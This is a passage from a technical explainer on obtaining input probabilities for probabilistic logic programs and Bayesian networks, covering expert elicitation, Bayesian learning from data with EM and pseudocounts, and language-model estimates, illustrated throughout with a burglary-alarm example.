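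Eliciting the 900 probabilities took five interviews of about two hours each. Van der Gaag and colleagues give a rate of 150 to 175 an hour, and *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, an earlier account of the project by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, gives 150 to 200. Nine hundred probabilities in ten hours is only 90 an hour, so the higher rates probably leave out explanations and breaks. Even 90 an hour was far faster than with the lotteries, partly because the elicitors had told the specialists that rough values would do for now, since the team would later refine only the influential ones.

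The specialists found this method much easier than the others. However, they co-wrote the paper and had already practised stating probabilities during the failed attempts, so their approval does not show how well the method would suit newcomers.

A more serious limitation for a program about burglaries is that the scale has no label between 0 and 15. Van der Gaag and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to extreme probabilities. Their specialists never seemed to want to express any, but the alarm program depends on two, the base rates of 0.01 for burglary and 0.02 for earthquake. On a line 10 centimetres long, these would be a millimetre apart. If the owner chose "improbable" for burglary and the elicitor recorded 0.15, the program would compute the probability of a burglary given the alarm as 0.964.

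### Trends

During the interviews, the specialists began to answer some questions by comparison. After describing how deeply polypoid tumours of a certain length grow, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were "10 per cent worse off". Van der Gaag and colleagues called such statements trends and used them to compute one set of probabilities from another.

The depth of a tumour has four levels, T1 to T4, and T4 is the deepest. After consulting the specialists, the team took "10 per cent worse off" to mean that a tenth of the patients at each level would have been one level deeper if their tumour had been ulcerating. Patients already at T4 stay there. If x₁ to x₄ are the probabilities for polypoid tumours, the probabilities y₁ to y₄ for ulcerating ones are:

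y₁ = x₁ − 0.1x₁
y₂ = x₂ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₁
y₃ = x₃ − 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₂
y₄ = x₄ + 0.1x₃

Suppose the specialists give 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the four levels in polypoid tumours. A tenth of 0.40 moves from T1 to T2, a tenth of 0.30 from T2 to T3, and a tenth of 0.20 from T3 to T4:

| depth | polypoid | leaves this level | arrives from the level above | ulcerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | – | 0.36 |
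| T2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| T3 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| T4 | 0.10 | – | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The new probabilities add up to 1 because every share taken from one level is added to the next. The specialists used trends of up to 20 per cent in either direction, and these produced 241 of the 900 probabilities.

Trends save time and suit the way doctors talk, but any error in the figures for polypoid tumours carries over to the figures for ulcerating ones. The phrase "ten per cent worse off" is also ambiguous. It could mean that ten patients in every hundred move from T1 to T2, which would lower the first probability from 0.40 to 0.30 instead of 0.36.

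van der Gaag and colleagues could compare 23 trends with patient records. In eight cases, neither the original probabilities nor the adjusted ones differed significantly from the records. In another case the original numbers were wrong, but applying the trend to the recorded frequencies gave the right result. The other 14 trends did not show up in the data, though for four of these a weaker trend or one in the opposite direction fitted. The comparisons often involved very few patients, and the team did not draw firm conclusions from them.

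### How good were the numbers?

Of the 900 probabilities, 412 were exactly 0 or 1. The table for the cancer's stage accounts for 144 of these. The stage follows by definition from the depth and spread of the tumour, so these 144 values aren't evidence of overconfidence.

Among the remaining probabilities, van der Gaag and colleagues looked for signs that the printed numbers had influenced the specialists. Of the probabilities that the specialists gave directly, excluding 0 and 1, about 20 per cent matched a number on the scale. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because someone who rounded every answer to a multiple of 5 per cent and used all of them equally often would choose one of the scale's five inner numbers about 26 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence is that six of the ten most frequent direct answers, including 0 and 1, were printed on the scale.

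The records of the 156 patients allowed a comparison with real frequencies, but only for 368 of the 900 probabilities. Thirteen variables were missing from the records altogether, and some combinations of characteristics did not occur in any patient. For each frequency p based on n patients, the team calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in a small sample:

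p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For example, half of the 66 patients who could swallow only liquids had lost more than a tenth of their weight. The interval for this frequency runs from 0.38 to 0.62. Among patients who could swallow nothing, the frequency was 0.60, but there were only five of them, so the interval is wider, from 0.17 to 1.

The specialists' number fell inside the interval in 250 of the 368 cases, or 68 per cent. The intervals were 0.25 wide on average, so a number could often be wrong by 0.1 and still fall inside. But if every number had been exactly right and the intervals had worked as intended, about 350 would have fallen inside.

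The formula accounts for some of the failures. If none of five patients has a symptom, p is 0 and the interval has no width, so a specialist's reasonable estimate of 0.02 would fail the test. The 68 per cent therefore suggests that many of the estimates were roughly right, but it does not measure how accurate they were.

The team then tested the whole network. They entered each patient's symptoms and test results and compared the most probable stage with the one in the records. The two stages matched for 80 of the 156 patients, or 51 per cent.

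When van der Gaag and colleagues looked for the reasons, they found faults in some of the records. The specialists now thought the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients. Other records combined test results from before an operation with a stage that surgeons determined during it. Many records also included whether the cancer had reached certain lymph nodes but not which test had established this, so the elicitors had nowhere to enter the information. The team corrected the errors, added three variables for missing tests, and entered the unattributed lymph node findings as test results. The network now gave the recorded stage for 132 patients, or 85 per cent.

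The improvement therefore came partly from giving the network more facts about the spread of the cancer, on which the stage depends, and not from better probabilities for the original variables. The team checked every patient's record, including those the network had already staged correctly, which makes the corrections fairer. But the 85 per cent reflects the graph, the cleaned records and the probabilities together, so a network with somewhat different probabilities might have done as well.

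### Experts' estimates against patient records

An experiment in Leeds in 1972 changed only the input probabilities in a diagnostic system, to isolate their effect. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues had built the system to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of seven diagnoses, including pain with no specific cause. The original input probabilities came from real patients' records, which took a great deal of work to collect.

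Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) argued in *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* that a shortage of patient data was holding back computer diagnosis and that doctors could supply the probabilities instead. Leaper, de Dombal and two colleagues tested this idea by running their system on 472 patients, once with probabilities from 600 recorded cases and once with estimates from six clinicians. The system diagnosed 91.1 per cent of the patients correctly with the recorded data and 82.2 per cent with the estimates, a difference of 42 patients, according to *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review of 58 diagnostic systems. According to Hasman, the Leeds group concluded that large surveys of patients were still necessary.

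Small errors can matter in such a system because Bayes' theorem multiplies them. Suppose that, given six independent symptoms, the true probabilities make ordinary stomach pain four times as likely as appendicitis. If a clinician overstates by 50% how strongly each symptom points to appendicitis, the computed odds of appendicitis will be too high by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and its probability will be 0.74 instead of 0.20. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a clinician with a fixed picture of a typical case may overstate every symptom that fits it.

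Rogers and colleagues mention another comparison with the same outcome, a 1974 study by Birk and colleagues in which a system was 84 per cent accurate with medical records and less than 70 per cent accurate with doctors' estimates. But Gustafson's group found in 1971 that estimates worked as well as recorded frequencies and took less time and money. It is hard to say why the results differ without knowing how each group questioned its doctors.

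Frequencies recorded at one hospital may not hold at another, as the Leeds group discovered when other hospitals adopted the system. Family doctors referred a different mix of patients to each hospital, which changed the base rates. Hasman adds that doctors in different places understood the same medical terms differently. An expert who knows the new hospital can help adjust the old numbers.

Doctors' estimates for individual patients are often far from the observed frequencies. *Generating pre-test probabilities*, a paper on how doctors judge a disease's probability before testing, finds that earlier studies mostly indicate poor accuracy. *Estimating disease likelihood*, an editorial, discusses a survey that compared clinicians' estimates for three written patient descriptions with values from clinical rules based on observed frequencies. For angina and stroke, slightly more than half of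 the clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the rule's value. For deep-vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, fewer than one in ten did. Most of the errors were overestimates, possibly because doctors fear missing a serious illness more than ordering an unnecessary test.

Twenty percentage points is a wide margin. If the right value for trips_e is 0.3, it would allow anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the two values that gave 0.820 and 0.476 above. According to the editorial, its reference values are averages, and the frequencies behind each average would probably lead a doctor to take the same action. An estimate can therefore be inaccurate without harming the patient, as long as it leads the doctor to the same action as the right value would.

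### Combining several experts

Asking more than one person brings in different kinds of knowledge. Renooij cites research suggesting that about three experts is best and describes two ways to use them. The elicitor can collect separate estimates and combine them mathematically, but then the experts can't learn from one another. Or the experts can discuss the question until they agree, which risks letting the most forceful person decide. The two specialists in the oesophagus project agreed on every mark, so the finished network does not record any disagreement between them.

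The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have proved reliable. Each expert first answers test questions from their field whose answers the elicitor knows. A technician might estimate how many of 1,000 alarms of a certain model failed last year. For each question the expert gives three figures: a low one that they think the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one that they think it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that they think it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

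Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, Cooke compares the observed shares sᵢ of the N answers with the expected shares pᵢ:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as D. Two technicians might do as follows:

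| | below the lowest figure | lower middle | upper middle | above the highest figure | calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| first technician | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| second technician | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The second technician is overconfident, since half of the true values fall outside ranges that should contain nine tenths of them. Cooke multiplies each calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts cannot do well by giving uselessly wide ones. But narrow ranges cannot make up for a calibration score thousands of times smaller, so the second technician gets almost no weight.

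The weights can change the program's results considerably. If the first technician gives 0.3 for trips_e and the second gives 0.05, a simple average is 0.175, and the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.722. With Cooke's weights, the burglary probability stays close to 0.603. Whether the weights improve the result depends on how well someone who is good at estimating failure rates also knows what earthquakes do to alarms. Test questions that resemble the event are harder to find for rarer events.

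Other procedures rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down their judgements privately. They then explain their reasons to each other, and a facilitator helps them agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them all. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts give private estimates before and after the discussion, and the result is the average of the second set. They can change their minds when they hear a good argument, but they do not have to agree with the group.

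In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) examined how more than 500 experts answered test questions. Weighting experts by their performance gave better predictions than treating them equally, and the differences between experts were too large and consistent to be luck. This supports testing experts before relying on them, though testing does not guarantee good probabilities when every available expert is badly calibrated.

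Few people who build probabilistic models use any of these procedures. Mikkola and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, attribute this partly to a lack of methods that fit into the way modellers work and do not take too much time and effort. In the oesophagus project, the elicitors spent about 50 hours preparing questions for ten hours of interviews, and another 10 to 25 hours processing the answers. The alarm program for a whole street would take much less work because it has only four probabilities. At five lottery choices each, a technician could supply them all in 20 choices.

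## Learning the numbers from data

A technician bases the estimate for trips_e on the past alarms they remember. A computer could instead calculate input probabilities from a written log. Premise 2 of the objection would then not hold wherever someone had kept suitable records. Whether records are suitable depends on both how many there are and which facts they cover.

### Counting

Suppose the owner records everything for 1,000 nights. There are 10 burglaries, 9 of which trip the alarm, and 20 earthquakes, 6 of which trip it. No burglary and earthquake fall on the same night. The four inputs are then 10/1,000 = 0.01, 20/1,000 = 0.02, 9/10 = 0.9 and 6/20 = 0.3.

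These are maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the recorded events as probable as possible. If the burglary rate is p, a particular sequence of 1,000 nights with 10 burglaries has probability p¹⁰(1 − p)⁹⁹⁰, which is highest at p = 0.01. The same holds for a variable with more than two values. As *Inference of Abstraction for Grounded Predicate Logic* (2025) notes, the maximum-likelihood estimate for each value is its share of the records.

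The thousand nights include only 10 burglaries and 20 earthquakes, so the estimates for burglary and trips_e are imprecise. Their standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n), are 0.003 and 0.10, each about a third of the estimate.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Most logs leave something out. The owner may write down when the alarm rings but sleep through a small earthquake. The usual remedy is expectation maximisation (EM), which fills the gaps with probabilities and then counts. Sato and Kameya (2011), in *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-statistical Modeling*, adapted it to logic programs for Sato's language PRISM. It works as follows:

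1. Choose starting values for the unknown inputs.
2. For each record, use the current inputs to compute how probable each unrecorded fact is. Adding these probabilities over all records gives an expected count for each fact.
3. Divide each expected count by the number of records to get the new input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of the records stops rising.

For example, take a log of 1,000 nights that shows 30 alarms and nothing else. The owner trusts the rule strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 but wants to learn the base rates, starting from 0.01 for burglary and 0.02 for earthquake. With these values the program predicts only about 15 alarms. Step 2 gives:

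| | nights | P(burglary) | expected burglaries | P(earthquake) | expected earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm rang | 30 | 0.603 | 18.1 | 0.410 | 12.3 |
| alarm silent | 970 | 0.0010 | 1.0 | 0.0141 | 13.7 |
| **total** | **1,000** | | **19.1** | | **26.0** |

With the new base rates of 0.0191 and 0.0260, the program predicts about 25 alarms. Further rounds bring the rates to about 0.024 and 0.028, and the program then predicts 30.

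No round of EM can make the records less probable, but Sato and Kameya point out that EM maximises this probability only locally. It can stop at values that are better than those nearby but worse than others further away.

The systems differ mainly in how they carry out step 2. PRISM, like Poole's original language, requires that only one explanation of an observation can be true at a time. A programmer would have to rewrite the alarm program to meet this condition, and Sato and Kameya warn that such rewriting takes exponential effort in larger programs.

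LFI-ProbLog, a learning method for ProbLog, avoids the restriction. It turns the program and an incomplete record into a weighted logical formula, from which existing software can compute the probabilities (*Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, 2013). EMBLEM, another EM system, uses compact decision diagrams for the same purpose, according to Riguzzi's survey *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming*.

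EM also assumes that the gaps in the records have nothing to do with what happened. In an example from Sato and Kameya, someone walks past a road and a lawn, looks at one of them, and notes whether it is wet. EM can use these notes as long as the walker's choice of what to look at does not depend on what is wet. An owner who records every alarm but only half of the silent nights violates the assumption. The log would show 30 alarms in 515 nights, so EM would fit the base rates to an alarm rate of 0.058 instead of 0.03.

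### Gradients and neural networks

Another way to learn the inputs is to compute a gradient, which measures how much the probability of the records would change if each input rose slightly. The software then moves every input a small step in the direction that makes the records more probable, and repeats the calculation. This suits programs in which a neural network supplies the probabilities, because the software can't set the network's output by counting and has to adjust the network's internal parameters instead.

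DeepProbLog learns in this way. In the best-known example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the program sees two images of handwritten digits and is told only their sum. A network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and an ordinary rule adds the digits:

```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.
```

Suppose the two digits sum to 1. The network gives the first image probability 0.5 of being a 0 and 0.4 of being a 1, and gives the second image probability 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.7 of being a 1. The first is a 0 and the second a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the first is a 1 and the second a 0 with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Given the sum, the first image is therefore a 0 with probability 0.35 / 0.43 ≈ 0.81. Training raises the network's 0.5 towards 0.81, even though nobody has labelled the image.

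The expectation step of EM would compute the same 0.81. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) prove that EM and the ordinary gradient method give the network the same gradient when the inference is exact. A practical advantage of EM is that the software does not have to pass a gradient through the logical part. When Seibt and colleagues trained a network to add 15-digit numbers, EM took 2 minutes and reached 75 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary gradient method took 8 minutes and reached 73 per cent.

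They also tested a shortcut called hard EM, which keeps only the most probable explanation of each record. With four-digit numbers, its average accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for standard EM. Hard EM can also go wrong on the alarm log. With starting values of 0.01 and 0.02, a burglary is the most probable explanation of an alarm, so hard EM would attribute all 30 alarms to burglaries, and the base rate for earthquakes would become 0 and stay there.

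*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a current system for this kind of learning, avoids listing every explanation of an answer. It fixes one fact at a time and stops as soon as the remaining facts cannot change the result. In the alarm program, once burglary and trips_b are both true, the alarm rings whatever the earthquake facts are, so the search could add the combined probability of four worlds, 0.009, in one step. DPNL can also end the whole search early and return a lower and an upper bound on the probability.

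Valentin and colleagues trained several systems on sums of two N-digit numbers, again without labelling any digit. The table gives the share of sums each system got right and its reasoning time per training example:

| | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 0.910 (0.03 s) | 0.832 (6.1 s) | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 0.912 (0.006 s) | 0.827 (0.27 s) | 0.723 (1.9 s) |
| DeepProbLog | 0.910 (0.48 s) | timed out | timed out |
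| A-NeSI, best variant | 0.895 (0.02 s) | 0.658 (0.03 s) | 0.702 (0.01 s) |

A-NeSI replaces exact reasoning with a neural approximation. Its developers reported 0.926 for four-digit numbers after much longer training, so the table mainly shows how much each system learns from a short run. DPNL's result for eight digits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

These networks learned useful probabilities that no expert supplied, but their accuracy on sums does not show that the probabilities are well calibrated. The task also has an advantage over the burglary example, because some sums determine both digits. A sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, and a sum of 18 only from two nines. If every training pair added up to 9, a network that classified each digit d as 9 − d would fit the data perfectly and get every digit wrong.

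### What an alarm log cannot settle

A log that contains only alarms has the same defect as those sums of 9. Suppose the owner keeps it for so long that chance no longer matters, and the alarm rings on 1.4946 per cent of nights, just as the original program predicts. With the rule strengths fixed at 0.9 and 0.3, many pairs of base rates predict this frequency:

| burglary | earthquake | alarm | burglary, given the alarm |
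|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0498 | 0.0149 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0469 | 0.0149 | 0.060 |
| 0.005 | 0.0350 | 0.0149 | 0.301 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0149 | 0.603 |
| 0.0166 | 0 | 0.0149 | 1 |

All five rows fit the log equally well, and another million nights of alarms would not change that. Yet the answer to the owner's question ranges from 0 to 1. Statisticians call such inputs non-identifiable because different values give the same probabilities to everything the records could contain.

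EM still returns a single pair of base rates, which depends on the starting values. When the program's predicted alarm rate matches the rate in the log, the expected number of burglaries equals the current base rate times the number of nights, so step 3 leaves the base rate unchanged. If EM starts with the pair in the first or fourth row, it therefore returns that same pair.

From other starting points it moves only until the predictions match. Three runs on the log with 30 alarms in 1,000 nights end in different places:

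| method | starting rates | final rates | burglary, given the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.024 and 0.028 | 0.73 |
| small gradient steps | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.76 |
| EM | 0.001 and 0.0469 | 0.005 and 0.085 | 0.15 |

Each final pair predicts 30 alarms. An owner who picks a starting value without much thought, expecting the data to correct it, has in effect chosen which final pair the learning produces.

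Hidden facts do not always cause this problem. Sato and Kameya use the example of blood types, which depend on one gene from each parent. Type O requires two o genes, and type A requires either two a genes or an a and an o. If 36 per cent of people have type O, and the two genes are independent, the o gene has frequency √0.36 = 0.6. If another 45 per cent have type A, the two types together make up 81 per cent, so the a and o genes have a combined frequency of √0.81 = 0.9. The a gene therefore has frequency 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the b gene has the remaining 0.1. The blood type frequencies are enough to determine all three gene frequencies without observing any genes, whereas the alarm log gives only one frequency for two unknowns.

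Recording earthquakes as well would make it possible to learn the base rates, as long as the rule strengths are known. If trips_b is unknown too, the log determines only the product of the probabilities of burglary and trips_b, which is 0.009. A base rate of 0.018 with a rule strength of 0.5 fits as well as 0.01 with 0.9. Whether this matters depends on the query. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is 0.606 with the first pair and 0.603 with the second, but when the alarm is silent, the probabilities are 0.0091 and 0.0010.

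### The zero problem

A short log can give a wrong probability even if it records every burglary. If the true rate is 0.01 per night, there is about a 5 per cent chance of no burglary in 300 nights. Counting would then estimate the probability of burglary as 0/300 = 0, and the program would rule out a burglary even if the alarm rang and the owner found a broken window. EM cannot correct the zero, because its expected count is always a multiple of the current value.

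The standard remedy is to add pseudocounts, imaginary observations that represent a prior opinion. If the prior estimate is q, with the weight of α imaginary nights, and the log shows c burglaries in n real nights, the new estimate is:

(αq + c) / (α + n)

Suppose a prior estimate of 0.01 counts as 2 burglaries in 200 imaginary nights, and the data contain 300 nights with no burglary. The estimated probability of a burglary is then (200 × 0.01 + 0) / (200 + 300) = 0.004. With this estimate, the probability of a burglary if the alarm rings is 0.376. In EM, the programmer adds the imaginary burglaries and nights to the expected counts in the same way.

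The formula follows from Bayes' theorem if the owner's uncertainty about the rate follows a beta distribution, one of a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The formula gives the mean of the updated distribution. Some software instead keeps the whole distribution throughout the calculation.

Pseudocounts remove the zero but require two numbers, q and α, in place of one. The weight matters as much as the estimate. For the same 300 nights without a burglary and the same q of 0.01:

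| weight of the prior, in nights | new burglary rate | burglary, given the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.086 |
| 200 | 0.0040 | 0.376 |
| 2,000 | 0.0087 | 0.568 |

The prior estimate and its weight have to come from a source other than the log, such as an expert, an older survey or a language model.

### Making the rate uncertain

A probabilistic program does not automatically learn from the evidence a user enters. In the program for a street of houses, every house has its own fact with probability 0.01. If the user enters burglaries at sixty houses and asks about the next, the answer is still 0.01, because the facts are independent and the rate is fixed.

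For the program to learn, the rate itself has to be uncertain. The simplest way is to give the whole street one of two possible rates:

```
0.5::high_crime.
0.019::burglary(X) :- house(X), high_crime.
0.001::burglary(X) :- house(X), \+high_crime.
```

The symbol `\+` means "not". All the houses share the fact `high_crime`, so evidence about one house now affects the others. Before any evidence, each house still has a burglary probability of 0.5 × 0.019 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.01. Observing a burglary at one house raises the probability of `high_crime` from 0.5 to 0.95, and the burglary probability for the next house to 0.0181. If instead a hundred houses have had no burglary, the probability for the next one falls to 0.0035.

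A beta distribution does the same with every possible rate instead of two. For variables with more than two values, the equivalent is the Dirichlet distribution, which gives each value its own pseudocount. Turliuc, Dickens and colleagues built a language called peircebayes around such priors and described it in *Probabilistic Logic Programming*, a workshop volume edited by Riguzzi and Vennekens (2015). They observed that most existing logic-based languages had no way to state a prior over their probabilities. PRISM had one, but only for programs whose explanations do not overlap.

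Programs in peircebayes are abductive, which means that they search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. One of their examples explains the words in a set of documents by supposing that each word comes from a hidden topic. Suppose a topic can produce four words, and the programmer gives each word a pseudocount of 1. If the topic has produced the first word four times and the fourth word twice, the estimates are:

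- first word: (1 + 4) / (4 + 6) = 0.5
- second and third words: (1 + 0) / (4 + 6) = 0.1 each
- fourth word: (1 + 2) / (4 + 6) = 0.3

The two words that have not appeared remain possible. Peircebayes uses repeated random sampling to estimate the distributions because nobody observes which topic a word came from. Turliuc and colleagues tested it on the topic model and a model of rankings, and its results were similar to those of software written specifically for each model.

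A programmer can put a prior on a program's rules as well as its numbers. *Distributional Logic Programming for Bayesian Knowledge Representation* (Angelopoulos and Cussens, 2016) shows that a short logic program can generate every Bayesian network with a given number of variables, and give lower probability to networks whose variables have many parents. The data can then help to choose the graph, but the programmer has to supply another number, the size of the penalty for having many parents.

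### Expert priors in Markov logic

Expert opinion is harder to use in Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each logical formula instead of a probability to each fact. The probability of a world x is:

P(x) = exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases where the formula holds in world x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Worlds that satisfy more of the highly weighted formulas are more probable.

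A weight is not a probability, and it generally doesn't determine one by itself. If `burglary` is the only formula, a weight of ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6 gives it a probability of 0.01. Adding a formula with weight 2 for each of ten neighbours, "there is a burglary or this neighbour is asleep", raises that probability to 0.74, although the weight of `burglary` is still −4.6. A burglary makes all ten formulas true, so each one multiplies the odds of a burglary by 1.76. An expert who knows that the burglary rate is 0.01 cannot tell the programmer what weight to use without considering every other formula.

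In *Combining Subjective Probabilities and Data in Training Markov Logic Networks*, Pápai, Ghosh and Kautz let an expert state probabilities and have software compute the weights. If the expert gives consistent probabilities for all the formulas, the software treats them as imaginary data. The best weights then make each formula's probability equal to (αq + Nf) / (α + N), where q is the expert's probability, f is the observed frequency in N records and α is the weight of the expert's opinion. This is the pseudocount formula again, since Nf is the observed count.

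Experts sometimes give inconsistent probabilities, such as 0.5 for one statement but only 0.4 for "that statement or another one", which can't be less likely. For such cases, Pápai and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's probabilities and the expert's. The learned probabilities are then as close to the expert's as the laws of probability and the data allow.

They compared this with the older practice of converting an expert's probabilities directly into weights. In a model of smoking and cancer, they kept the expert's input for five formulas the same but added two formulas about friends and relatives. The probabilities of the five formulas moved by a total of 0.26 to 0.52 with the direct conversion, and by less than 0.05 with the new method.

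Another experiment shows that a prior can help when data are scarce. The model describes a system of three air compressors in an aircraft, which fails if at least two of the compressors fail. Pápai and colleagues gave the expert's opinion the weight of about 100 records and set each of the expert's probabilities too high or too low by up to 30 per cent of its true value. With 10 records, the models that used the expert's opinion were closer to the true distribution than a model trained on the data alone. From around 500 records onwards, all the models converged on the same result.

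### When data outweigh the prior

This is the convergence of opinion that defenders of subjective probability count on. With pseudocounts, it is easy to see why it happens. Two people who give their priors the same weight α but start from different estimates, q₁ and q₂, will differ after n nights by:

α × |q₁ − q₂| / (α + n)

This shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Suppose the two neighbours who started at 0.0001 and 0.1 each give their opinion a weight of 200 nights, and the true burglary rate is 0.01. After 300 nights with three burglaries, their estimates are 0.006 and 0.046. If the alarm then rings, the first puts the probability of a burglary at 0.48 and the second at 0.88. After 10,000 nights (about 27 years) with a hundred burglaries, those probabilities are 0.60 and 0.64.

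Pápai and colleagues prove a more general result for Markov logic. With enough data, their learning procedure ends as close as we like to the observed frequencies, whatever the expert said. The theorem assumes that every formula's observed frequency is above 0 and below 1. A log with no burglaries does not satisfy this condition, yet people most need a prior for rare events. The real compressors in their experiment, for example, fail so seldom that collecting suitable data would have taken too long, so they generated artificial records instead.

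A large set of records may also contain too little data for some inputs. In the original program, a burglary and an earthquake occur on the same night with probability 0.0002, or about once in 14 years. If the programmer uses a full conditional probability table, with a separate number for that combination, that number will depend mainly on the prior for most of the owner's life. For the same reason, many combinations of characteristics did not appear in the 156 patient records in the oesophagus project. A noisy-or computes the probability for a combination from nights with a single cause, but it assumes that the causes act independently.

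Convergence also requires that the prior does not exclude the true value. The program with high_crime allows only two rates, 0.019 and 0.001. If the true rate is 0.05, the probability the program assigns to 0.019 will approach 1 as evidence from more houses is added.

More data do not help with non-identifiable inputs. If the log contains only alarms, two owners with different priors will come to agree on how often the alarm rings, but they can disagree forever about how often a burglary is the cause. Because their predictions match, the disagreement may go unnoticed until they have to decide whether to call the police.

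All of these results assume that the process behind the data stays the same. This assumption failed when other hospitals, with different patients, adopted the Leeds diagnostic system. It can also fail over time in one place. Suppose the owner has recorded 30 burglaries in 3,000 nights, and then the burglary rate triples to 0.03. After another 300 nights with 9 burglaries, the full log gives a rate of 39/3,300 = 0.0118 and a burglary probability of 0.64 when the alarm rings. The last 300 nights alone would give the correct rate of 0.03 and a probability of 0.82, but the owner would have to know which nights to leave out.

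## Asking language models

A programmer who has neither records nor a willing technician can ask a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The owner could describe the house and the alarm, ask how likely an earthquake is to set it off, and have a number for trips_e within seconds. At ten seconds per question, a model would estimate the 900 probabilities of the oesophagus project in two and a half hours, but the estimates may not be accurate.

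### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A programmer can get a probability from a language model in two ways. One is to ask for a probability and read the reply, such as "0.3". This is a stated probability. The other is to use the probability the model computes for a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model produces text one token at a time and computes a probability for each token that could come next, so the programmer can ask whether the earthquake sets off the alarm and take the probability of the token "yes".

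The second method measures how likely the model is to produce a word, which can differ from how likely the event is. If 30 earthquakes in 100 trip the alarm, the best one-word answer to whether an earthquake will trip it is "no", and a model might give that word a probability of 0.98. The programmer would then enter 0.02 for trips_e instead of 0.3, and the probability of a burglary given the alarm would come out as 0.958 instead of 0.603. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that ordinary calibration would not fully solve this problem, because token probabilities describe text, while the tables of a Bayesian network describe variables that someone has defined.

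Researchers still use both methods. For a game of twenty questions, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes token probabilities from ordinary models but asks reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to state probabilities in their answers.

### Eighty published networks

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable et al., 2025) compares the two methods on eighty real Bayesian networks. Nafar and colleagues started from a public collection of more than 200 networks, described in *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024), and kept those with complete tables and at most 50 variables, all discrete. They gave each model the graph and a short description of the variables, and asked it to fill in the tables.

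The language model estimated the probabilities in a table in two ways. In the first, it estimated each entry separately, and the software then divided the estimates by their sum so that they added up to 1. In the second, it gave a whole row at once, such as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

To measure the error, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true distribution over the states x of a variable and q is the estimate, the divergence is:

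D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) / q(x)) (over all the states x)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the estimate gives a low probability to something common. Suppose the true value of trips_e is 0.3 and a model outputs 0.2. The divergence is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.8) = 0.041. A uniform guess of 0.5 would give a divergence of 0.119, and the token probability of 0.02 would give 0.832.

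For a whole network, the divergence is the sum over all rows of all tables, with each row weighted by how often its conditions occur. By this measure, the typical (median) results were as follows:

- Stated probabilities beat the uniform guess for every model without special reasoning training: GPT-4o and its smaller version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.
- Asking for one entry at a time worked better than asking for a whole row in seven of the eight models.
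- Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, trailed their non-reasoning counterparts, although o3 still beat the uniform guess when it gave one entry at a time.
- Token probabilities did worse than random numbers.

The models were using the content of the questions. When Nafar and colleagues swapped the variables' names at random, so that a question about smoking and cancer might become one about construction time and cancer, the answers were only slightly better than random numbers.

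### How much the comparison proves

A uniform guess is easy to beat when events are rare. For the base rate of burglary, whose true value in the alarm program is 0.01, even a very bad estimate does better than 0.5:

| estimate for burglary | divergence | burglary, given the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uniform) | 0.919 | 0.993 |
| 0.2 | 0.261 | 0.974 |
| 0.02 | 0.0045 | 0.754 |
| 0.01 (true) | 0 | 0.603 |

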